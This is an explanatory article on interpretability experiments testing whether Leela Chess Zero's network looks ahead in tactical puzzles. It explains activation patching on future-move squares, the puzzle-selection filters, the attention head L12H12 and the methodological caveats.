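# Do chess-playing neural networks look ahead? Evidence from interventions on Leela Chess Zero

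## The network, the question and the terms needed

Leela Chess Zero (Leela) is an open-source chess engine, a program that takes a position and returns a move. Volunteers develop it along the lines of AlphaZero, which DeepMind used in 2018 to show that a neural network could master chess by playing against itself. Leela is among the strongest engines in the world. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) reports that Leela, with recent networks, won three Top Chess Engine Championship events and beat the usual champion, Stockfish, in the final of one.

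Like AlphaZero, Leela combines a neural network that evaluates a position in one step with a search routine that uses the network to try out continuations. Since 2024, researchers have removed the search and studied the network alone. It still plays strong chess and solves puzzles in which the benefit of the best move appears several moves later, although its design contains no routine for working through future moves. The network may have learned such a procedure in training, or it may have learned a very large number of rules about what good moves look like. Jenner, Kapur and colleagues (2024) studied this question for Leela in *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network*. They chose chess partly because programmers know how to write look-ahead by hand, and so have some idea of what to look for inside a network.

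### A puzzle three moves long

One puzzle from that paper serves as the running example. Chess players name squares by a letter from a to h for the column and a number from 1 to 8 for the row. It is White's turn, and the only winning move is knight to g6, which checks the black king on h8. Black's only reply is to take the knight with the h-pawn. That capture clears the h-column, so the white rook can move from d4 to h4 and give checkmate. The knight move gives up a piece and is good only because of the rook move that follows.

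Chess players often use "move" to mean a turn by White and a turn by Black together. Programmers call one player's turn a ply, and Jenner and colleagues use "move" to mean a ply, as do the later studies. The knight's jump is the 1st move, the pawn's capture the 2nd, and the rook's mate the 3rd. The player solving the puzzle makes the odd-numbered moves and the opponent makes the even-numbered ones. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) continues the count to the 5th and 7th moves of longer puzzles. The principal variation is the whole sequence of best play by both sides.

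Every move has a source square, which the piece leaves, and a target square, where it lands. Here the 1st-move target square is g6 and the 3rd-move target square is h4. The 2nd-move target square is also g6, because Black captures the piece that just moved there.

### How the full engine picks a move

For any position the network returns two outputs. The policy gives a probability for every legal move, and the value estimates how the game will end. Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer* explains how the engine's Monte Carlo tree search combines them. The search builds a tree whose root is the position on the board, whose branches are legal moves, and whose other nodes are the positions those moves lead to. For each move it stores the policy's probability P, the number of visits N so far, and the average evaluation Q of the positions found below the move. Each visit starts at the root and follows,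 at every node, the move with the highest value of

Q + c · P · √N_total / (1 + N)

Here c is a constant that sets how much the search explores, and N_total is the number of visits so far to the position where the move is being chosen. Q is higher for moves that have turned out well. The other term is larger for moves that the policy rates highly, and it shrinks as the search tries a move more often. When a visit reaches a new position, the engine runs the network on it once, stores the policy there for later visits, and averages the value into every node on the way back to the root. After many visits, the engine plays the move it has visited most.

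The search can therefore select a different move from the one the network's policy ranks highest. A move with a low policy probability can still receive most of the visits if the positions that follow it score well. For example, the search may select a knight sacrifice to which the policy gave too low a probability, once it has reached the resulting checkmate.

The engine can also run without tree search. Leela Chess Zero's *Overview* lists a mode called "policyhead", which evaluates a single position and returns the move with the highest policy value. The interpretability experiments use essentially this setup. In a single run, called a forward pass, the network takes one position and outputs one set of move probabilities, with no search tree.

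### Inside the network

Jenner and colleagues studied T82-768x15x24h, the strongest network that the project officially supported when they began. The file name gives its dimensions, which are 768 numbers for each square, 15 layers, and 24 attention heads in each layer. They report that it has 109 million parameters (the numbers that training adjusts), about as many as GPT-2 small, an early language model. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek, 2025) studies the same network but gives a count of about 95 million. Neither paper explains the difference, and none of the experiments depends on the exact count.

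Leela's network is a transformer, the architecture behind today's language models. A language model splits text into tokens and keeps a vector, or list of numbers, for each one. Leela's network treats each of the 64 squares as a token, so it keeps one vector per square.

The input records which piece, if any, stands on each square, along with castling rights and similar facts. For each square, it also includes a fixed code for the squares that some piece could reach from it in one move. The board is always oriented with the side to move at the same end, so the network does not have to learn White's and Black's play separately. A learned transformation converts the input into 768 numbers per square. These numbers are the start of the residual stream, the running vector that each layer reads and updates. The network's numbers for one square at one layer are called the activations there, and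 the experimenters alter these activations.

Each layer works in two stages. Attention moves information between squares, and a small feed-forward network then processes each square separately. An attention head is one of the components that do the moving. For a receiving square i and a sending square j it computes a score e_ij from the two squares' vectors, and it turns the scores into weights, which Monroe and Chalmers (2024), in *Mastering Chess with a Transformer Model*, write as

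α_ij = exp(e_ij) / Σ_k exp(e_ik)

The weights for each receiving square add up to 1. The head passes square i a weighted sum of information from all 64 squares, and the weight given to square j, α_ij, is called an attention entry. Each head has 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries, so the network's 360 heads have about 1.5 million. Leela's network also has a module called smolgen, which adjusts the scores based on the whole position. Jenner and colleagues work with the combined weights and do not examine how smolgen helps produce them.

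Leela's attention runs in both directions, so every square can receive information from every other. In a language model that predicts the next word, a token can receive information only from earlier tokens. Attention can also carry information across the whole board in one step. The project's older convolutional networks passed it between neighbouring squares, so information about a piece on h8 needed at least seven steps to reach a1 (Leela Chess Zero, *Transformer Progress*, 2024).

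The network ends with its output heads, which are different from attention heads. The policy head computes a score, or logit, for each possible move using only the final vectors on the move's source and target squares. It discards illegal moves and converts the remaining scores into probabilities. The value head uses the vectors on all 64 squares to estimate the probabilities of a win, a draw and a loss. Both heads use the output of the same 15 layers, where most of the computation takes place.

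In the puzzle, the policy head scores the knight move using only the final vectors of g6 and of the square where the knight now stands. The chance of a rook mate on h4 can therefore raise that score only if the relevant information reaches one of those two squares before the last layer ends. Because the network's output ties the present move to its source and target squares, Jenner and colleagues took as their working hypothesis that the network might also represent future moves on their own source and target squares.

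However, the vector for h4 may also hold information about other squares. In a later, larger Leela network, the developers noticed that about half the heads in one layer drew on the same few, seemingly arbitrary squares. They suggest that the network may use those squares to store information about the whole board. The design therefore does not guarantee a link between a square and what its vector contains, so experiments have to establish it.

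### Taught by search, run without it

The network does not search when it picks a move, but its training data come from games that Leela plays against itself, with a full tree search before each move. According to Sandmann and colleagues, training pushes the policy for each position towards the share of visits that the search gave to each move, and the value towards the game's final result. If a search makes 600 visits and 450 of them go to one move, the policy's target for that move is 75%.

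According to Jenner and colleagues, the T82 network's developers trained it by supervised learning on tree searches by an earlier model. Monroe and colleagues note that generating the games typically takes hundreds of network evaluations per position, and the trained policy has to approximate their result in a single evaluation.

Training the network to reproduce the search's visit counts makes internal look-ahead plausible but does not demonstrate it. The counts depend on what happens several moves later, so a network that reproduces them must capture those consequences somehow. It could represent the later moves, or it could learn which features of a position tend to go with which search results.

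The network's playing strength on its own is known only roughly. Chess strength is usually measured by Elo rating, a scale built from game results on which a player rated 200 points above an opponent is expected to score about 75%. Jenner and colleagues cite a bot on the chess site Lichess that ran only the policy of a slightly smaller Leela network and reached ratings above 2600 in blitz and rapid games. They expect their own version to be somewhat stronger. In a 2024 post about the paper, under the same title, Jenner gives a rougher guess of about 2400 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation.

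Sandmann and colleagues tested the T82 network itself and got lower ratings: 2268 in a tournament they ran, and on Lichess 2306 in bullet, 2099 in blitz and 2237 in rapid. Their Lichess bots sampled the first five moves from the policy's probabilities to vary the openings, which may account for part of the gap. Ratings from different pools of players are also not directly comparable. All the figures fit Jenner and colleagues' description of the network as clearly below the best human players and far better than most amateurs.

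The results on puzzles are more uniform. The network's top choices solve 88.6% of 10,000 Lichess puzzles in Sandmann and colleagues' test, which normally requires every move of the solution. Monroe and colleagues report that a newer Leela network with 191 million parameters solves 93.5% of a set of 10,000 Lichess puzzles and reaches 2374 Elo on policy alone. Leela Chess Zero's *How well do Lc0 networks compare to the greatest transformer network* (2024) compares several of the project's networks with a 270-million-parameter chess transformer from DeepMind on hard puzzles. Jenner and colleagues interpret that comparison as showing that their version of the network performs roughly as well as DeepMind's.

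### Each position computed afresh

After Black's pawn takes the knight, the network receives the new position and starts again from the input. It keeps no activations from the earlier pass, so no plan or partial result carries over. If the rook's mate on h4 influenced the choice of the knight move, it did so within a single pass through the 15 layers.

So solving the whole puzzle is weak evidence of look-ahead. The network might pick the knight move because sacrifices on g6 often work in similar positions, then find the mate two plies later as a new and much easier problem. We can't distinguish this from look-ahead by watching the network play, so the researchers intervene on its activations.

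The original network takes the seven preceding positions as input along with the current one. This is a problem for experiments that compare a puzzle with a slightly altered copy, because the altered position never arose in a game and has no history. Jenner and colleagues tried feeding in blanks, repeats of the current position and invented histories. Usually the output hardly changed, but in some positions it changed a lot, for reasons they could not identify. So they finetuned the network (trained it a little further) until it behaved the same with or without a history, and ran all their experiments without one. The finetuned version was as strong as the original, both on their puzzles and in games between the two. Cruz also uses this version. Sandmann and colleagues mostly use the original and recover each puzzle's history from the game it came from.

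### Heuristic, look-ahead and search

Jenner and colleagues use "heuristic" to mean a rule that works from the current position alone. Their example is the knight fork, a knight move that attacks two pieces at once. Forks are often good, and a network could learn to play them from their shape on the board without representing any later moves.

Look-ahead means that the network represents future moves of a line and uses them to choose the present move. In the running example, a forward pass shows look-ahead if it contains information about the rook going to h4 and that information raises the probability of the knight going to g6. Information in the activations that doesn't affect the output is not look-ahead.

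Search also requires comparing several possible lines. Jenner's post describes how a network might examine one promising line, find that it fails, and play a generally safe move without examining any alternative. That would be look-ahead, but arguably not search. The paper focuses on positions with a single clearly best line and makes no claim about search in this sense. Jenner strongly suspects that Leela sometimes compares lines, based on anecdotal observations that the team could not turn into systematic experiments.

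Search in this sense would take place inside the network during one forward pass, unlike the Monte Carlo tree search around the network, which the experimenters removed. Jenner and colleagues do not claim that the network looks ahead in every position. Many positions require no calculation even from a human player, and the paper selects tactical puzzles because look-ahead should matter most there. It is disputed whether the definition also covers a network that has only learned to recognise multi-move patterns.

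### Log odds

Most of the experiments change something inside the network and measure how far the correct move loses support. The measure is log odds. If the policy gives the correct move probability p, its log odds are

ln(p / (1 − p))

Log odds are 0 at a probability of 50%, positive above it and negative below it. The log-odds reduction is the log odds before the intervention minus the log odds after it. This scale suits a policy network because it tracks the scores that the policy head produces. If the correct move's score falls by 1.5 and all other scores stay the same, its log odds fall by exactly 1.5. Jenner and colleagues apply the same formula to the value head, using the probability of winning.

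Two reductions in log odds recur in the results, 1.5 and 1.88. A fall of 1.5 divides the odds by about 4.5, and a fall of 1.88 divides them by about 6.6. The resulting change in probability depends on the starting probability.

| Probability before | After a fall of 1.5 | After a fall of 1.88 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 18% | 13% |
| 90% | 67% | 58% |
| 99% | 96% | 94% |

If the correct move starts at 50%, either reduction leaves it below 20%. If it starts at 90% or more, the same intervention leaves it above 50%, so it is still the network's first choice. A large log-odds reduction shows that the altered activations supported the correct move, but it does not by itself mean that the network would have played a different one.

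## Patching the squares of future moves

Jenner and colleagues hypothesized that the network represents a future move on that move's own squares. In the running example, information about the rook's mate would be stored at h4, and damaging that information should make the network less likely to choose the knight move to g6. Activation patching does this in a controlled way by replacing the activation at one place in the network with the activation from the same place in a run on a slightly different position. The experimenter then measures how the output changes.

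### Three runs of the network

In the running example's puzzle, h6 is empty, so the rook can check the king on h8 from h4. In the altered copy, h6 is occupied, which blocks the check, so the knight sacrifice no longer leads to mate. Researchers call the puzzle the clean position and the altered copy the corrupted position. The experiment has three steps.

1. In the clean run, the network processes the puzzle, and the experimenter notes the probability of the knight move.
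2. In the corrupted run, the network processes the altered copy, and the experimenter stores the vector for every square at every layer.
3. In the patched run, the network processes the puzzle again, but at one layer the experimenter overwrites one square's vector with the stored one. The remaining layers then run as normal.

The effect of the patch is the drop in the log-odds of the knight move from the clean run to the patched run. Each puzzle has 64 × 15 = 960 combinations of square and layer to test.

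If patching h4 at layer 10 produces a large reduction, then the h4 vector held information that the network needed to favour the knight move and that differs between the two positions. Patching does not detect the use of information that the positions share. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) illustrates this with a language model that completes "Angela Merkel is the leader of" and "Joe Biden is the leader of". Patching between the two prompts finds the components that deal with the person but misses those that do the same job in both cases, such as any that make the model answer with a country. In the chess example, the black king stands on h8 in both positions, so the patch cannot show whether the network uses the king's location.

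The direction of the patch determines what it tests. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, describe running the network on the corrupted input and restoring one clean activation. Heimersheim and Nanda call this denoising. Jenner and colleagues use the opposite order, which Heimersheim and Nanda call noising. Denoising tests whether an activation is sufficient to restore the behaviour, while noising tests whether it is necessary to maintain it.

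Noising a component and restoring it can give different results. Suppose the network favours the knight move only if components A and B both support it. Noising either one then breaks the behaviour, but restoring just one in the corrupted run does nothing. If either component alone is enough, noising A has no effect because B is still intact. Heimersheim and Nanda point out that real language models contain such backups. When experimenters disable certain attention heads, other heads partly compensate, and in one study they made up about 70% of the loss. A small effect from noising is therefore weak evidence that the network does not use a square. A large effect is more informative, because it shows that the rest of the network did not compensate for the damage.

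Heimersheim and Nanda recommend measures that, like log odds, follow the network's scores. But log odds can mislead too, because a patch that only scrambles the network's output will also lower the log odds of a move the network had strongly favored. Any drop from patching h4 should therefore be compared with the effects of equally large interventions on other squares.

### Choosing the puzzles

Jenner and colleagues took 900,000 puzzles from Lichess, which generates them automatically from games between people. In each, the side to move has an advantage that only one move preserves, and the recorded solution is at least three moves long. Jenner writes in his post about the project that early experiments on tactical puzzles gave noisy results and often small effects, probably because many of the puzzles were easy enough to solve by pattern matching.

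The team therefore filtered the puzzles with a much weaker network, Little Demon 2. It is a convolutional network from the Leela project with 390,000 parameters, about 1/280 as many as the network under study. A puzzle had to meet three conditions to stay in the set.

| Network | Moves it must rate | Probability required | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Little Demon 2 | every move by the side solving the puzzle | at most 10% | the moves should be hard to find |
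| Leela | every move by the side solving the puzzle | at least 50% | the experimenters need to know which line to look for |
| Little Demon 2 | the opponent's first reply | at least 50% | the 3rd move should be predictable |

In the running example, the weak network must give a probability of at most 10% to the knight move and, once Black has captured, to the rook move. It must give the pawn capture at least 50%. Leela must give each of the two white moves at least 50%, which makes each its first choice.

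Jenner and colleagues use only puzzles that Leela solves. When it fails one, it may still be representing a future line, but there are many wrong lines and the experimenters would not know which squares to patch. The condition on the opponent's reply ensures that there is a single 3rd move to test. If Black had two good answers to the knight move, White's next move would depend on which one Black chose.

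About 22,500 puzzles passed, or 2.5% of the starting set. Most of the others were removed because the weak network could solve them. Lichess publishes difficulty ratings based on people's attempts, but Jenner and colleagues preferred to measure difficulty for neural networks, an approach that also works in domains without human ratings.

They set the thresholds by judging whether a few puzzles seemed interesting, not by tuning them on the results of interpretability experiments. Sandmann and colleagues add that neither this set nor their own was selected for look-ahead mechanisms, so the selection did not build in any effects. The conditions do depend only on the two networks' outputs, not on activations on particular squares, so the filter does not determine which square matters. But according to Jenner's post, the team settled on the weak-network filter after getting noisy results on the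 unfiltered puzzles, and the filter made the results "instantly cleaner". The average effect therefore comes from a set on which the team already knew that effects were clearer.

### Making the corrupted positions

The choice of corrupted position determines what patching can find. Jenner writes that when the team used a random other position from the dataset, many parts of the network seemed important and the experiment localised little, because the two positions differed in too many ways. Small changes made by hand that affected the best move for a non-obvious reason worked much better, and the team then automated the search for such changes.

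For each puzzle, the procedure first generates candidates by making one change at a time:

- adding a pawn of either colour on an empty square;
- removing a pawn;
- moving any other piece to an empty square.

Discarding illegal positions typically leaves a few hundred candidates. Jenner and colleagues left out other changes, such as moving pawns, solely to keep the search manageable. Each candidate then has to pass three filters.

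- Leela's probability for the original best move must fall below 10%. If the move remains good, there is no reason to expect patching to have an effect.
- The weak network's log odds for that move must not fall by more than 0.2. A fall of 0.2 takes a probability of 10% to about 8%. Larger falls often had an obvious cause, such as a new enemy pawn attacking the square where the piece lands.
- Leela's value output, measured as the chance of winning minus the chance of losing, must not rise by more than 0.1. Without this condition, the original move might lose support only because the change had created a far better one, for instance by putting the enemy queen where it can be captured.

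From the remaining positions, the procedure picks the one that changes the weak network's probabilities over all moves the least. It measures this difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which compares each of two probability distributions with their average and is zero when they are identical. The chosen change therefore ruins the best move according to the strong network but leaves the weak network's output almost the same. An example is blocking a square on the path of a rook that has not yet arrived.

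Zhang and Nanda's experiments on language models support using realistic corrupted inputs. They compared adding random noise to the vectors of key words in a prompt with swapping those words for similar ones, such as the Colosseum for the Eiffel Tower. When they looked for the layers that store facts in GPT-2 XL, noise produced a peak two to five times as high as swaps did. They suspect that noise puts the network in a state unlike any that normal inputs produce, and they recommend swaps. A legal chess position with one extra pawn is much more like a swap than like noise.

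The first filter also gives a scale for judging the results. Leela gives the best move a probability of at least 50% in the clean position and less than 10% in the corrupted one, so the move's log odds drop by more than 2.2 in every puzzle. Replacing all 64 vectors at any layer would reproduce the full drop, because the later layers would then receive exactly what they receive in the corrupted run. The filter therefore guarantees that some combination of squares matters at every layer, and the experiment helps identify which squares.

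### From the altered square to the future move

In the running example, the square where patching has the largest effect depends on the layer. In the early layers it is h6, where the altered copy differs. In the middle layers h4, where the rook will give mate, becomes important. In the last layers g6, the square the knight is about to move to, has the largest effect.

The averages over the whole puzzle set follow the same order. At layer 10, patching the 3rd-move target square reduces the log odds of the correct move by 1.88 ± 0.04 on average, which would lower a 50% probability of that move to 13%.

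The early and late effects follow from the network's design. At the input, the two positions differ only on the corrupted square, so every later difference must start there. At the output, the policy head reads the 1st-move target directly, so patching that square lowers the move's score. The design does not require information to collect on the 3rd-move target in the middle layers.

Jenner and colleagues compare this effect with a demanding baseline. In each puzzle, they patch each of the 61 squares other than the corrupted square and the target squares of the 1st and 3rd moves, and record only the largest effect. At layer 10, this largest effect averages 0.55 ± 0.01, enough to lower a probability of 50% to about 37%. The baseline is demanding because it uses whichever square turns out to have the largest effect in each puzzle, while the solution fixes the 3rd-move target in advance. Patching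 the 3rd-move target still has an effect more than three times as large.

This comparison rules out the possibility that any damage at layer 10 would have had the same effect. It also makes it unlikely that the 3rd-move target is just one of many squares that happen to matter in a tactical position. Jenner made this argument in an interview with Filan, *Erik Jenner on Learned Look-Ahead*.

The effect varies widely between puzzles. The margins of ±0.04 and ±0.01 are two standard errors, so they measure the precision of the averages. With 22,500 puzzles, a standard error of 0.02 implies a standard deviation of roughly 3, which is larger than the mean. In the interview, Jenner says that the effects are often large where they occur, cutting a probability of 50% or 60% to 10% or less, but that they are not very consistent. Some puzzles show essentially no effect even after the filtering. The team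 looked at some of these by hand and could usually find a reason, though Jenner concedes that these explanations perhaps should not convince readers. Jenner and colleagues also warn in the paper that unknown systematic errors could be far larger than the statistical ones.

The overall pattern is the same for the network's other output, the value head. The first version of the paper, which Jenner and colleagues released in June 2024, covers only the policy, but the conference version repeats the patching with the value head and measures the fall in the log odds of winning. Because the two heads share 15 layers, this adds less than a second experiment on a separate network would, but it does show that the result is not a quirk of how the policy head scores moves.

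### Mixed positions inside the network

Patching puts the network in a state that no chess position would produce. The h6 vector comes from a run in which h6 is empty, while the h4 vector comes from one in which h6 is blocked. If the later layers respond to such mixtures in ways they never respond to real positions, a large effect could mislead us about how the network normally chooses its move.

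Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) show in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* that several common interventions push activations outside the range that a network produces on its own. In their account, this divergence is harmless if the later layers ignore it, but it can be pernicious if it activates a hidden pathway, a part of the network that is inactive on natural inputs.

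Grant and colleagues give the example of a network with three hidden units that sorts inputs into two classes, A and B. They take an input from class B and add the average difference between the classes, which changes the output to A. In one of the two cases, however, the output changes only because the third unit switches on, and no natural input in either class activates that unit. They stress that the harm depends on the claim. Such a result can still show that the activation controls the output, but it is poor evidence about the network's usual mechanism. The look-ahead claim is about the usual mechanism, so the criticism applies to it.

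Measuring how often this happens is hard because nobody knows the true mechanism of a large network. To get around this, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, added their own hidden pathways to four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. The pathways are inactive on all the ordinary test prompts, so Liu and Chen could check exactly which interventions relied on them. They then developed a test that keeps later units within their natural range and measures how much of the intervention's effect disappears, and applied it to the unmodified models.

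Their result for full patches, which replace a whole vector with one from another run, is reassuring because Jenner and colleagues use the same kind of patch. No successful full patch in the unmodified models depended on later units leaving their natural range. The interventions that most often went wrong were found by an optimiser, and the chess experiment does not use any of that kind.

Liu and Chen's test offers only limited reassurance. It detected 80% to 94% of the cases in which a planted pathway drove units outside their usual range, but at most 2.6% of those in which each unit stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Mixing activations from two chess positions creates this kind of unusual combination. The test also covers only feed-forward units at one position in the text, and leaves out attention, which has to carry any information from h4 to g6. Nobody has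 applied the test to a chess network.

Patching any square creates a mixture of two positions, yet most patches at layer 10 have little effect. A general sensitivity to mixtures would not explain why patching the 3rd-move target has a much larger effect. The comparison is imperfect, because patching a square whose vector hardly differs between the two runs creates hardly any mismatch. Part of the larger effect at h4 may therefore reflect how much its vector changes. But a large change there would also need explaining, since the contents of h4 itself are the same in both positions.

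A separate difficulty concerns the size of the effect. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, show that noising does not measure one component's contribution in isolation. Write Y(rest, h4) for the log odds of the correct move, where the first entry says which run supplies the rest of the network and the second says which run supplies the h4 vector. The two directions of patching then measure:

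noising effect = Y(clean, clean) − Y(clean, corrupted)

denoising effect = Y(corrupted, clean) − Y(corrupted, corrupted)

The noising effect equals the denoising effect plus an interaction, which measures how much the importance of h4 depends on everything else. Suppose the network favours the knight move only when the h4 vector indicates an open path for the rook and other squares indicate that the king has no escape. Damaging h4 in the clean run would then have a large effect, but restoring it in a badly corrupted run would have little. The figure of 1.88 therefore measures how much the 3rd-move target matters when the rest of the position is intact. It is not that square's share of the decision, and the effects of different squares need not add up to the total.

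Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that the interaction is small when the component and its surroundings change little between the two runs. They also compared how noising and denoising rank attention heads in language models. The rankings were nearly identical (correlation 0.996) when the prompts differed only in whether one word was singular or plural. With less similar prompts, the correlation fell as low as 0.15 in GPT-2 medium. Changing one piece on a chessboard is closer to changing one word, but Jenner and colleagues picked changes that shift the network's output by more than 2.2 in log odds. The activations in the middle layers may therefore differ a good deal even though the boards look alike, so the interaction could still be sizeable.

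The effect on the 3rd-move target is still large. Patching shows that information on that square supports the choice of the current move and is sensitive to a detail that spoils the later one. It does not show what the information is or how the network computed it, including whether the network worked through the line or recognised a learned pattern.

### Squares that matter less than expected

Jenner and colleagues find no similar effect for the opponent's reply, though one might expect it if the network worked through the line move by move. In most of their puzzles, the reply has no separate square to patch, because the 2nd move lands on the same square as the 1st, as when the pawn captures the knight on g6. Where the squares differ, the 2nd-move target is one of the "other squares", so its effect cannot exceed the baseline's small maximum. Cruz repeated the patching on the same network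 with puzzles grouped by which moves share a target square, and found no group in which a separate 2nd-move or 4th-move square played a significant direct role.

Jenner and colleagues suggest two reasons. The opponent's move is usually obvious in these puzzles, so the network may need little information about it. Or losing that information may not lower the network's evaluation of the 1st move, since a sacrifice looks no worse when the network no longer represents the opponent's best reply.

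The null result for the opponent's reply may also be due to how the puzzles were selected. The weak network has to find the reply easily, and its output has to stay nearly unchanged in the corrupted position. In many puzzles the reply is therefore probably the same in both positions. Any information about it would then be nearly the same in both runs, so swapping it would have little effect. The null result therefore does not show that Leela fails to represent the opponent's move, and Cruz's attempts to read that move directly from the activations suggest that it does represent it.

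The results for source squares count more clearly against the original hypothesis, which covered them as well as target squares. In the running example, the rook starts from d4, so damage there might be expected to matter as much as damage on h4. But the experiments show an effect mainly on target squares, for both the 1st and 3rd moves. Cruz likewise found negligible effects on source squares. The result for the 1st move is odd because the policy head uses both of the move's squares to score it. Jenner and colleagues say they do not know the reason.

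The effect on the 3rd-move target also depends on whether the first two moves land on the same square. When they land on different squares, the effects are weaker, although the general pattern is the same. The first two moves land on the same square in 83% of the filtered puzzles, compared with 47% of the original collection. Most of these same-square puzzles are sacrifices, in which the player gives up a piece and the opponent takes it. Jenner and colleagues think the filter keeps more of them because sacrifices are especially difficult for the weak network.

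Cruz sorts the puzzles more finely and gets a similar ranking. He labels each puzzle by its sequence of target squares, so 112 means that the first two moves go to the same square and the third goes to a different one.

| Pattern | What happens | Effect of patching the last move's target |
|---|---|---|
| 112 | the opponent captures on the square the player moved to, and the player then moves elsewhere | strong |
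| 123 | all three moves go to different squares | moderate |
| 122 | the player's second move lands where the opponent has just moved | weak |

Cruz observes the same ranking at the end of some longer lines, where he also finds effects for the 5th and 7th moves. This suggests that the network processes different tactics differently, which a single average over all puzzles hides. Jenner and colleagues suggest that some of the components they found may specialise in sacrifices. In that case, patching would have revealed a procedure for one family of tactics, which is less general than the term "look-ahead" implies.

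The overrepresentation of sacrifices raises the overall average of 1.88. If the effect were zero in all the puzzles with different squares, the average in the rest would have to be about 2.27. Restoring the original mix of 47% and 53% would then give an overall average of about 1.06. Since the effect with different squares is smaller but not zero, the average for that mix would lie between 1.06 and 1.88. Even the lower bound is nearly twice the baseline of 0.55, although the baseline would probably shift too. This calculation changes only the proportion of sacrifices and does not add back the easy puzzles that the filter removed.

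### Beyond the selected puzzles

The puzzles were selected twice. Lichess picked positions with one winning move from ordinary games, and the filter then kept 2.5% of the puzzles. In a reply to a comment on his post, Jenner says that, anecdotally, the mechanisms are "much less prevalent in random states". He adds that much of Leela's strength comes from very good decisions in normal positions, which accumulate over a game. The patching results therefore cannot explain most of the network's playing strength, even if they explain how it solves some of its hardest puzzles.

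The selection suits the paper's aim of finding out whether the network has learned look-ahead at all. Jenner describes the filtered set as a way to study what the network does better than the weaker one, leaving out whatever both can do. If the effect is real in even a few thousand positions, the network has learned to use information tied to a future move. Measuring how often it does so would require patching a representative sample of positions.

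A random sample of positions would be difficult to study with the same method. Many ordinary positions have several reasonable moves and replies, so there is no single third move whose target square the experimenters could patch, and often no small change to the position that makes one clearly correct move bad. A weak average effect could mean either that the network looks ahead less in random positions or that the experimenters are patching the wrong squares.

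The evidence is also limited to puzzles that Leela solves, which leaves out cases where the network represents a future line but plays a bad move anyway, or follows a line that does not work. Sandmann and colleagues later applied the same patching method to puzzles where the network finds the solution at an intermediate layer but gets the final output wrong.

When Filan asked about positions where the method finds nothing, Jenner guessed that some look-ahead is always going on, because it is probably hard for neural networks to switch off whole circuits depending on context. In easy positions, simpler rules might be enough to determine the move, so disrupting the look-ahead would not change the output. That would fit both the strong effects in difficult puzzles and the missing effects elsewhere. But patching measures only influence on the output, so it would also find nothing if the network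 did no look-ahead in those positions.

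## Cutting the attention links between squares

In the running example, the information on h4 can support the knight move only if it reaches g6 or the knight's current square, so one or more attention heads must carry it there. Jenner and colleagues looked for such heads and then cut individual links inside them.

### What zeroing one entry removes

From each square j, a head computes a short list of 32 numbers, v_j. The receiving square g6 gets the sum of these lists, each multiplied by an attention entry:

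input to g6 = Σ_j α(g6, j) · v_j

Zero-ablation sets a chosen part of the network to zero. Setting only the entry α(g6, h4) to zero removes the term for h4 from the sum for g6. The other 63 squares still contribute to g6, and the head works as before for every other receiving square.

Patching h4 is a broader intervention that tests whether the information on the square matters. It replaces all 768 numbers there, so every later head that reads from h4 gets altered information. A cut tests one route by which that information could travel. It leaves the h4 vector unchanged, so the other 23 heads in the layer and every head in later layers can still read it.

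Patching removes only what differs between the puzzle and its altered copy, whereas zeroing removes everything the link carries, including anything that would be the same in almost any position. But zeroing doesn't need an altered copy, so the result doesn't depend on how the experimenters chose one.

### L12H12

To find candidates, Jenner and colleagues patched the output of one head at a time, using the same pairs of positions as before. One head, L12H12 (head 12 in layer 12), had a much larger average effect than any of the other 359. Numbering starts at 0, so two of the network's 15 layers come after this one.

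Vasil Georgiev, a co-author of the paper, first noticed the head and guessed that it moves information from the 3rd-move target square to the 1st-move target square. The attention entries fit his guess. In 29.8% of the puzzles, the largest of the head's 4,096 entries is the one for moving information from the 3rd-move target to the 1st-move target. If every entry were equally likely to be the largest, this would happen in about 0.02% of puzzles. Jenner and colleagues describe the head as moving information "backward in time", from a later move's square to an earlier move's square, although the network processes only one position in a single pass.

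A large entry is only a hint. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead* (2024), a blog post explaining the paper, points out that attention weights show what a head selects but not what it computes from the selection. In the other 70% of puzzles, a different entry is larger.

Cutting these links gives stronger evidence. The network has 15 × 24 × 4,096 = 1,474,560 attention entries. Zeroing one of them, the 3rd-to-1st entry in L12H12, lowers the correct move's log odds by more than 1.5 in over a tenth of the puzzles, or more than 2,000 positions. Zeroing the head's other 4,095 entries together has a much smaller effect. Jenner told Filan that switching off another head entirely, chosen at random, also does very little. The paper repeats the test on the value head and gets the same result.

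The control is milder than it may seem, because 4,032 of its 4,095 entries deliver information to squares other than the 1st-move target, and only two layers remain in which that information could still affect the move's score. The fairest comparison is with the 63 other entries that deliver information to the 1st-move target. The control includes all of them, so the single link still has the larger effect.

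The position of L12H12 in the network also fits the patching results. The target square of the 3rd move matters most around layers 10 and 11, and the target square of the 1st move matters most after layer 12. Jenner and colleagues regard this head as one mechanism behind the shift.

Sandmann and colleagues took the running example and calculated the move probabilities the network would give if it stopped after each layer. The knight move's probability is 16% after layer 10, 35% after layer 11 and 53% after layer 12. The rise at layer 12 would be expected if information about the mate reaches g6 in that layer. But the knight move was already the top choice after layer 9, so part of its support came from something other than the information arriving at layer 12.

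### Where the link does not dominate

When the first two moves of a puzzle land on different squares, the result for L12H12 reverses, and zeroing the other 4,095 entries does more damage than cutting the 3rd-to-1st link. In all the paper's other experiments, the effects are weaker in these puzzles but the pattern stays the same.

The control also does more damage in these puzzles than across the full set. Jenner and colleagues suggest that L12H12 may perform a different function here, though a less important one, since patching the whole head has a much smaller effect. They also checked whether the head was sending the information to the 2nd-move target instead, but cutting that link had even less effect.

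The 10% figure therefore mostly reflects sacrifices, which make up most of the 83% of selected puzzles where the first two moves share a square. If the rate were exactly 10% overall and zero where the squares differ, it would be about 12% where they are the same. With those same rates, the overall figure for the original puzzle collection, where only 47% of puzzles have a shared square, would be less than 6%.

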